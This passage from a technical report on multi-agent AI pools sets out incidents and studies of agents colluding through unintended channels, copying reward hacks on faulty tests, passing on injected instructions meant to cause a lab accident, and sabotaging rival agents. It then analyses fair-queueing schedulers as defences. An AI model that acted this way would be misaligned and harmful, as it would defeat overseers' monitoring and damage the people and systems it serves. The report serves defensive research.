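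Anthropic expects more variety in real deployments, where agents have different histories and come from different companies. That is fair, but a single company's pool is likely to resemble the experiments more than the open market. Using several models may not add enough variety either. Yang and colleagues point out that shared prompts or sources of evidence can also make agents behave alike. If a company runs four models on one common memory, its agents may still behave as a single group.

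Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, discusses three incidents that involved many agents at once. In the first, OpenAI's agents set up an unintended channel during a cybersecurity test and used it to coordinate an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute found instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinating through public code repositories across test runs that were supposed to be separate. In the third, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents.

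The third case does not fit the model at all. Each of those agents may have done its part in good faith, so the number of compromised agents could be zero even though the group as a whole did harm.

The first case fits, but its cause is unclear. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and was using models with fewer refusals. Anderson notes that an agent would probably have found the channel only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents may have corrupted each other, or they may all have been inclined to cheat because they were in the same situation. Anderson distinguishes these two routes, which an operator would need to handle differently. Cutting contact between agents helps against the first, but only real differences between the agents or their environments help against the second. Anderson also argues that a monitor should run on a different model from the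 agents it watches, preferably one from another family. In the four-group pool, a monitor that belonged to one of the groups could fail at the same time as that group's 25 agents.

### Cheating that agents copy

The best measurements of spread between agents come from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

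When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their colleagues' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents who saw a cheating submission that the check had accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Agents often copied a cheat even after it was caught. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat in the record copied it, and the rejection was visible to nearly all of those 59. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Later agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code could not pass.

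Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. When an unmarked record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut that to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Agents could carry the habit of cheating to another task, but it apparently mostly did not pass to a fresh agent. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32 percent of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. Restarting agents may therefore undo much of the damage, as long as they do not pick up the habit again from the shared record.

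The effect of one accepted cheat varied widely by model. It raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may not hold in other settings, because Vaid cites another study in which a slightly older Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

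Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the latest code of six neighbours without any marks. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12 percent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how fast cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

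These agents cheated on a test rather than overloading a server, and cheating may even take less computing than honest work. The results show how fast behaviour can spread between agents but give little evidence of how much delay it causes. But agents copied most when a behaviour looked like a success in a shared record, and a script that floods a queue and gets its owner's jobs through would also look like a success there.

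### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Unlike Vaid's experiments, in which nobody attacked the agents, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied a deliberate attack on a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun their normal work, the researchers sent one of them a message designed to cause a destructive accident, and watched whether the others passed it on and acted on it. They never sent it to the manager, who had authority over the rest, or to the engineer who ran the robot and could have caused the accident alone. For each of five models and each defence, they ran 36 simulations with twelve versions of the message.

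Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 23 percent of runs on average, and in half of the runs with the weakest model, GPT-4o mini. Agents usually passed the instruction on in their own words, so a filter for the original text would have missed most copies.

The defences had a price, which the researchers measured by giving agents odd but harmless requests.

| Defence | Runs without the accident | Harmless requests accepted |
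|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 percent | 87.1 percent |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2 percent | 52.3 percent |
| Instruction to resist and warn others | 87.8 percent | 60.7 percent |
| False memory of having refused an attack | 83.3 percent | 87.5 percent |
| False memory of having refused and warned others | 90.0 percent | 87.6 percent |

With one version of GPT-4o, the instruction to resist and warn others stopped every attack, but the agents accepted only 17 percent of the harmless requests. A pool like that would have a low Δ and a good bound even while its clean agents turned down much of their work, because the bound measures delay but not refusals. The false memories mostly avoided this problem. All five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but testing a defence on harmless requests as well as attacks is still a sound method.

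### Clean agents that turn on each other

Agents can also become hostile without an attack or a bad example, as they did in an Anthropic experiment. Three copies of a model were rewriting the same program in different languages. Each copy had its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all of them could reach. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours per run.

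Every model tested resorted to sabotage. Some agents killed competing processes with looping scripts, and some disguised their code as another agent's or as a harmless system monitor. Others considered that their rivals might be real colleagues and gave up. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, but Anthropic found that more capable models were not always more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating.

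A security team that estimated Δ from the risk of hijacking would have put it at zero here. All three agents turned hostile together because their instructions could not all be satisfied. The risk came from how the work was assigned, so testing any one agent alone would not have revealed it. The bound would also have left out most of the harm, because it covers longer waits on a busy server and not killed processes.

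### How the bound changes as compromise spreads

A simple model shows what spread does to the guarantee. It is constructed here and does not come from any of these studies. Let f be the share of agents that are compromised. In each round, a clean agent turns with probability βf, and the operator restores a fraction r of the compromised agents to normal. The share in the next round is then

f + βf(1 − f) − rf.

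With r = 0, a β of about 0.475 reproduces the rise from 11 to 30 percent in Vaid's networks. Vaid does not state whether the networks with warnings also started at 11 percent, but if they did, their β was about 0.03.

The table starts with five compromised agents in the pool of 100. Each cell gives the number of compromised agents, b, and, after the slash, the bound b + 2 + 1/(b + 2). The bound assumes that compromised agents can load every resource and that clean agents adjust to each new round without regret.

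| Round | No countermeasure | Early warnings | Half of the compromised agents restored each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 / 7.1 | 5 / 7.1 | 5 / 7.1 |
| 1 | 7.3 / 9.4 | 5.2 / 7.3 | 4.8 / 6.9 |
| 3 | 14.9 / 17.0 | 5.5 / 7.6 | 4.3 / 6.5 |
| 5 | 28.8 / 30.8 | 5.8 / 8.0 | 3.9 / 6.1 |
| 10 | 82.3 / 84.3 | 6.8 / 8.9 | 3.2 / 5.4 |

If r exceeds β, compromise dies out. Otherwise, the compromised share settles at 1 − r/β, so restoring 30 percent of the compromised agents in each round would slow the spread but still leave about 37 of the 100 agents compromised. Resistant agents also slow the spread. If half of the pool ran on a model that never copied its neighbours, compromise would initially spread half as fast, and restoring a quarter of the compromised agents per round would be enough to end it.

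The value of β is rough because it comes from one model and one programming problem, and because it mixes copying with cheating that began independently. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 agents under study, so it can't have caused the first 11 percent by itself. In the model that uses β, every agent can influence every other, whereas Vaid's agents saw only six others. Cheating reached 26 percent where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours and 34 percent in networks with random links, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

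The assumption about regret is the weakest part. A round in Vaid's experiments was one submission, with at most 20 tool calls, so a clean agent gets at most 200 observations of the servers in ten rounds. With ten shared servers, the guarantee for the weighted majority algorithm still allows a regret of about 7.6 after 200 observations. It also assumes that the best server stays the same long enough to be worth finding, but in the first column the number of compromised agents has risen sixteenfold after ten rounds.

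## Schedulers and limits that cap the harm

Most defences so far depend on finding the compromised agents, warning the clean ones, or restoring agents faster than compromise spreads. A scheduler, the program that decides which waiting request a server handles next, can limit the harm without any of these. It only has to stop each agent from taking much more than its share, whoever that agent serves. This works if the scheduler can tell one agent's requests from another's and measure how much of the server's capacity they use.

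### One heavy user under three rules

Suppose the company's servers together complete 1,000 equal requests a minute, and every clean agent always has one request waiting. If the pool held only the 95 clean agents, each would complete about 10.5 requests a minute. Now add five compromised agents that flood the queue. (The figures in this example are calculated here.)

A first-come-first-served server handles requests in order of arrival, so each agent's share of capacity is proportional to the number of requests it keeps in the queue. *Equinox* (2025) reports that most production deployments of language models work this way. If each compromised agent keeps 20 requests waiting, the queue holds 195 requests and each clean agent completes only 5.1 a minute.

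A limit of 30 requests a minute per agent, three times an equal share, holds the five compromised agents to a total of 150 and leaves 850 for the others.

Fair queueing, which engineers developed for computer networks in the 1980s, puts each client in its own queue and gives busy clients equal amounts of service. A client that needs less than its share gets all it asks for, and the others divide the rest.

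| Requests each compromised agent keeps waiting | First-come-first-served | Limit of 30 requests a minute | Fair queueing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 20 | 2.05 times | 1.18 times | 1.05 times |
| 1,000 | 53.6 times | 1.18 times | 1.05 times |

The table shows how much longer clean agents wait because of the five malicious agents. Under fair queueing, each clean agent's share of capacity falls from 1/95 to 1/100, a slowdown of about 5 percent, and the attacker gains nothing by flooding. Gairing's model uses a pool of 100 clean agents as its baseline. Compared with that pool, there is no slowdown, because each agent would have had 1/100 anyway.

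The 5 percent figure applies only when every agent is always busy. If only five clean agents are active, five busy compromised agents halve their speed. If only one clean agent is active, it runs at a sixth of the speed it would have without them. Fair queueing guarantees each agent at least 1/100 of capacity, but an agent that usually gets more can still lose a lot.

The limit looks almost as good as fair queueing in the table, but only because all the requests are the same length. If compromised agents send requests 20 times as long as normal, five of them can demand the pool's whole capacity with just ten requests a minute each, which the limit allows. A limit also applies when nobody else needs the server. To guarantee equal shares, the company would have to set it at ten requests a minute per agent, and with only 20 agents active, 80 percent of the capacity would go unused.

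### The Virtual Token Counter

Older network scheduling algorithms don't carry over directly to language-model servers because they use each packet's length before sending it, and the length of an answer can't be determined until the model has finished it. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter, which adds tokens to each client's count as the server processes them.

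1. Every client has a counter, which starts at zero.
2. When the server has memory for another request, the scheduler picks the client with the lowest counter among those with requests waiting. It takes that client's oldest request and adds the request's input tokens to the counter.
3. Each time the model produces an output token for a client, the scheduler adds two to that client's counter. Output counts double because the model has to produce it one token at a time, while it can process input tokens in parallel.
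4. When a client with nothing waiting sends a new request, the scheduler raises its counter to the lowest counter among the waiting clients, unless it is already higher. If nobody is waiting, the scheduler uses the counter of the client that left the queue last.

The fourth step prevents clients from saving up credit. Without it, an agent that had been idle all night could monopolise the server in the morning until its counter caught up. When Sheng's team tested a version without this step, one client was partly idle for five minutes and later received far more than its share.

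The guarantee concerns any two clients that both have requests waiting throughout some period. The service they receive, measured in weighted tokens, differs by at most

2 × max(w<sub>p</sub>L, w<sub>q</sub>M),

where L is the longest allowed input, M is the number of tokens that fit in the server's memory, and w<sub>p</sub> and w<sub>q</sub> are the weights of input and output tokens. The limit doesn't grow with the length of the period or with the number of requests a client sends. Sheng and colleagues also prove that no scheduler can guarantee less than half this difference if it never interrupts a running request and never holds back a request that fits in memory.

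On the test server, M was 10,000, so the permitted difference is 40,000 weighted tokens, or about 52 requests with 256 tokens each of input and output. That is small when two clients share a server all day, but not when 100 do. If the server processes 1,000 weighted tokens a second, each of 100 busy clients gets 36,000 an hour, so one client could fall more than an hour's service behind another and the guarantee would still hold.

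A second theorem puts an upper limit on how long a client with no requests waiting or running waits for the server to start its next one. The limit doesn't depend on how fast other clients send requests, but with 100 clients sharing a server it is 66 minutes. Actual waits are usually much shorter. In one test, a client sent 30 requests a minute, less than half the server's capacity, while a second client steadily increased its rate to well over half. The first client's response time hardly changed.

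The researchers also replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, with 27 clients of very different activity.

| Rule | Tokens processed per second | Largest difference in service (lower is more equal) |
|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 777 | 760 |
| Limit of 5 requests a minute | 340 | 144 |
| Limit of 20 requests a minute | 694 | 447 |
| Limit of 30 requests a minute | 747 | 694 |
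| Virtual Token Counter | 779 | 368 |

The strictest limit gave the most equal service by turning away work the server could have done, which cut throughput by more than half. The Virtual Token Counter halved the difference found under first-come-first-served without reducing throughput.

### Equal shares and Gairing's bound

Fair queueing also fixes two weaknesses in Gairing's bound. The argument for this is original to this report. Suppose every agent always has work for each server it uses, and all agents bring equal amounts. A server that divides its time equally among L clients takes L times as long to finish each client's work as it would if it served that client alone. Delay is then proportional to load, with no steep rise near capacity, even on a server that is never idle. A compromised agent counts as one client however many requests it sends, so it can't add more than one unit of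 load to any server.

These are the first two conditions of Gairing's proof. With Δ = 5 and equal risks, the exact bound of 7.14 therefore holds even if compromised agents try to send 40 times the normal load. Without fair queueing, the weighted bound for such agents was 216. The bound of 7.14 still requires clean agents to choose their servers well and every resource in the pool to have a fair scheduler. Fair queueing doesn't limit reach, so a compromised agent can still claim a full share of every server it can access.

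### Guarantees from before language models

*Making Greed Work in Networks* (Shenker, 1994) studies a single network switch whose users choose how much traffic to send. Its Fair Share rule sorts traffic into priority levels. The top level holds all of the lightest user's traffic and an equal amount from every other user. The next level holds the rest of the second-lightest user's traffic and an equal amount from each heavier user, and so on. Whatever the heaviest user sends beyond the second-heaviest user's rate waits behind all other traffic.

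If a server completes one request a second on average and each of its ten users sends 0.05 requests a second, a request takes two seconds on average under either first-come-first-served or Fair Share. If one user raises its rate to 0.5, the server runs at 95 percent of capacity, and everyone's average delay under first-come-first-served rises to 20 seconds. At a rate of 0.6, the queue grows forever. Under Fair Share, the other nine users still wait two seconds on average in both cases, because the top priority level carries the same traffic as before.

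In general, with N users on a server of capacity 1, a user who sends at rate r never waits longer on average than

1/(1 − Nr),

which is the delay if all the others sent at the same rate. Shenker proves that this holds even if the others are malicious, and that Fair Share is the only rule in a broad class that always gives this protection. It gives none to a user who wants more than an equal share of the server, since the formula has no finite value once Nr reaches 1.

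Shenker also proves that users under Fair Share reach a single equilibrium if each eventually discards any sending rate that always does worse than some other rate. Under first-come-first-served, three or more identical users who adjust at the same time can overshoot and move further from equilibrium with each correction. Shenker's users choose how much to send, not which server to use, so the result doesn't solve the crowding seen in experiments with language models, but it suggests that part of the instability comes from the queue rather than the agents.

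Fair Share protects each user's service. An operator may instead want a particular outcome for the whole pool, such as giving the only free GPU to the agent that needs it most. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) asks when a planner can design rules that produce the desired outcome even if up to k players may do anything. Neither the planner nor the other players know who these k players are or how they will behave.

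Eliaz replaces the Nash equilibrium with a stricter condition. No non-faulty player may gain by deviating, whichever k of the n players are faulty and whatever they do, as long as the other non-faulty players keep to their equilibrium choices. With k = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With k = n − 1 each player's choice must be best whatever everyone else does. Eliaz proves that suitable rules exist if there are at least three players, k is less than n/2 − 1, and the desired outcomes satisfy two technical conditions. In a pool of 100 agents, the rules could tolerate up to 48 compromised agents, and nobody would have to estimate how likely agents are to be compromised.

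However, the result assumes that the players know one another's preferences, and an agent in a pool rarely knows what the others' tasks require. The number of players is also fixed in both Eliaz's model and Shenker's.

### One agent that counts as twenty

Equal division gives a larger share to anyone who can appear as several clients. *A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks* (2012) lists gaining a disproportionate share of resources among the uses of false identities in networks. If each of the five compromised agents can pose as 20 clients, the scheduler divides the resource among 195 clients, and each clean agent's share falls from 1/95 to 1/195. This slows clean agents by a factor of 2.05, the same slowdown the compromised agents caused under first-come-first-served by each keeping 20 requests in the queue.

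False identities undermine the other guarantees too. Shenker's N rises from 100 to 195, so his formula protects only agents that need less than 1/195 of the server. Eliaz's condition allows at most 96 faulty players out of 195, and there are now 100.

A common defence is to make each identity cost something. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fails to the extent that one paid resource can support several identities. Suppose a provider requires a payment card for every account but accepts the same card for five accounts. An attacker then needs four cards for 20 accounts, so a provider that assumes one card per account overestimates the cost of the attack fivefold. The paper gives exact tests for when such an overestimate occurs and how large it can get, and shows that a low enough cap on sharing prevents it.

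A company that runs its own pool has an easier task, because it issues the identities. A hijacked agent can pose as 20 clients only if it can create keys or accounts, or start other agents that the scheduler counts separately. Many agents have legitimate reasons to start sub-agents, but doing so can still give their users an advantage. Shenker described opening several connections at once as a form of cheating, even when the user means no harm.

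*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines fair shares in a way that removes this advantage. The agent that started a task gets one share, which it divides among all the sub-agents working on that task. An agent with 20 active sub-agents gives each of them a twentieth of a share, and in the running example the slowdown returns to 5 percent. However, the scheduler must know which agent started which. A sub-agent that opens a new session under another key would count as a new task.

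The reverse problem arises when many agents share one key. The Virtual Token Counter then keeps a single counter for all of them and serves their requests in order of arrival. A company that buys model access from a provider is usually in this situation, because the provider's quotas typically cover a whole organisation or project. The company can put its own fair queue between its agents and the provider and release requests no faster than the quota allows. A thief who calls the provider directly with a stolen key bypasses that queue, so the key should work only from the company's own machines.

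### Costs that the counter misses

A scheduler can only equalise what it measures, and tokens are a crude measure of what a request costs. *Equinox* notes that requests with equal token counts can use very different amounts of a server's resources. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, argue that memory is usually the bottleneck, because the server has to keep a request's text in its cache until the answer is complete. For a request with p input tokens and d output tokens, they measure the cost as memory held over time:

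pd + d²/2.

For a request with 1,000 input tokens, raising the output from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens increases its memory use, summed over the time it runs, 40-fold. The Virtual Token Counter's charge rises only sevenfold, from 3,000 to 21,000. A compromised agent that produces very long answers could therefore use almost six times as much memory as its charge reflects.

Justitia, the scheduler in the paper, also treats all the requests of one agent as a single job. It works out the order in which the agents would finish if they shared the server equally, then serves them in that order, letting each use as much of the server as it can. In tests with 300 agents, the average completion time was 57.5 percent shorter than with the Virtual Token Counter. Under Justitia, 92 percent of the agents finished no later than under that older scheduler, and the worst delay was 26 percent.

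Justitia sets the order using a prediction of each agent's resource use, which it makes when the agent arrives and doesn't revise. The predictions were off by 53 percent on average, but this did little damage in the tests, where even random errors of up to a factor of three lengthened the average completion time by only 9.5 percent. An attacker's errors would be deliberate. A hijacked agent that looks like a small job and then runs for hours would keep its early place in the order, and the proof that no agent falls far behind its fair finishing time would no longer apply.

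Duru, a scheduler from Lee's group, measures time instead of relying on predictions. It estimates how long an agent's completed work would have taken on an otherwise empty server and compares this with the time the agent has actually spent waiting and running, adjusted for its fair share. Duru runs the agents that are furthest behind first. If an agent falls below its fair share and the server is full, Duru pauses others to admit it. Across 15 combinations of models, workloads and hardware, Duru reduced the slowdown of the worst-served 1 percent of agents by 44.4 percent on average, with throughput between 91.8 and 127.4 percent of the baseline. The slowdown got worse in one combination because long inputs interfered with other agents' output on the same server, which reordering could not prevent. The tests replayed ordinary coding work, so they don't show how well Duru would handle an agent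 that tries to exploit it.

These schedulers all manage model servers, but agents also wait for databases, search services and sandboxes, which often have no fair scheduler. Suppose a clean agent spends half its time on the model server and half on a database that handles requests in the order they arrive. If five compromised agents each keep 20 requests in each queue, the model-server half takes 1.05 times as long and the database half takes 2.05 times as long, so the whole task takes 1.55 times as long. An attacker who knows this would concentrate on the database.

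### What isolation costs

The strictest protection is to give every agent a fixed share of the hardware. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this is often too expensive because fixed shares leave capacity unused. Many systems therefore choose softer forms of isolation. Suppose each agent in the pool of 100 needs the servers a tenth of the time. If each has a fixed hundredth of the capacity, every task takes 100 times as long as it would on the whole system. If active agents share the capacity equally, each one competes with 9.9 others on average, so its task takes about 10.9 times as long. Five compromised agents that are always busy raise this to 15.4. Fixed shares would prevent that increase, but every task would take more than six times as long as it does under attack with equal sharing.

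Limits can waste work when a task takes several model calls. Khan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications*, analysed a day of traffic from 34 applications on Microsoft's Copilot and found that about 27 percent of requests involved more than one call. If a user reaches the limit partway through a task, the system has already done some of the work but the user gets no answer. A single application could waste more than 30,000 tokens this way. Khan and colleagues propose applying limits only when the system is overloaded, and only between tasks.

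They also criticise the Virtual Token Counter for giving abusive users the same share as everyone else. In the running example, the five compromised agents keep 5 percent of the capacity for as long as they remain in the pool. A scheduler that can't identify the compromised agents can't avoid this without also cutting clean agents' shares. Khan's system sets limits according to what is normal for each application, which would catch an agent that floods the queue but not one that stays within the normal range.

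The largest drawback of keeping agents' shares equal may be lost cache reuse. An agent's successive requests usually begin with the same long text, so the server can reuse its stored results for that text. Serving one agent's requests together maximizes this reuse, while switching between agents can force the server to process the same text again.

*Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that combines the two aims. It gives each client a budget of Q weighted tokens. Among clients with budget left, it first serves the request whose opening text best matches what is in the cache. It deducts only new input and output from the budget, and it refills the budgets once every waiting client has used up its own. The service that two busy clients receive then differs by at most 2(U + Q), where U is the most that a single round of work can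 deduct from a client's budget. With the memory of Sheng's test server, inputs of up to 1,000 tokens and a budget of 20,000, this limit is 82,000 weighted tokens, about twice the Virtual Token Counter's. When several servers share the work, the limit grows in proportion to their number.

Cao and colleagues tested the multi-server version with one misbehaving client, which sent either far more requests than the others or much longer inputs. On average, well-behaved clients waited about three times as long under the Virtual Token Counter as under the new scheduler, and 2.9 times as long under Preble, which balances cache reuse against load but doesn't guarantee fairness. The Virtual Token Counter's strict fairness slowed the whole system down, so in these tests well-behaved clients fared about as badly as they did with no fairness guarantee.

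Too much reuse of cached text is also dangerous. When Lee's group tested a scheduler that keeps an agent's text in memory while the agent waits for its tools, throughput on one set of coding tasks rose to 3.5 times that of first-come-first-served. But as the server filled up, the slowdown of the worst-served agents, relative to a fair share, rose from 3.5 to 25.5. No agent in that test was malicious, but a compromised agent could deliberately hold on to memory by repeatedly returning just before the server discarded its text. An operator who wants the cache's benefit therefore also has to limit how long an idle agent may occupy it.
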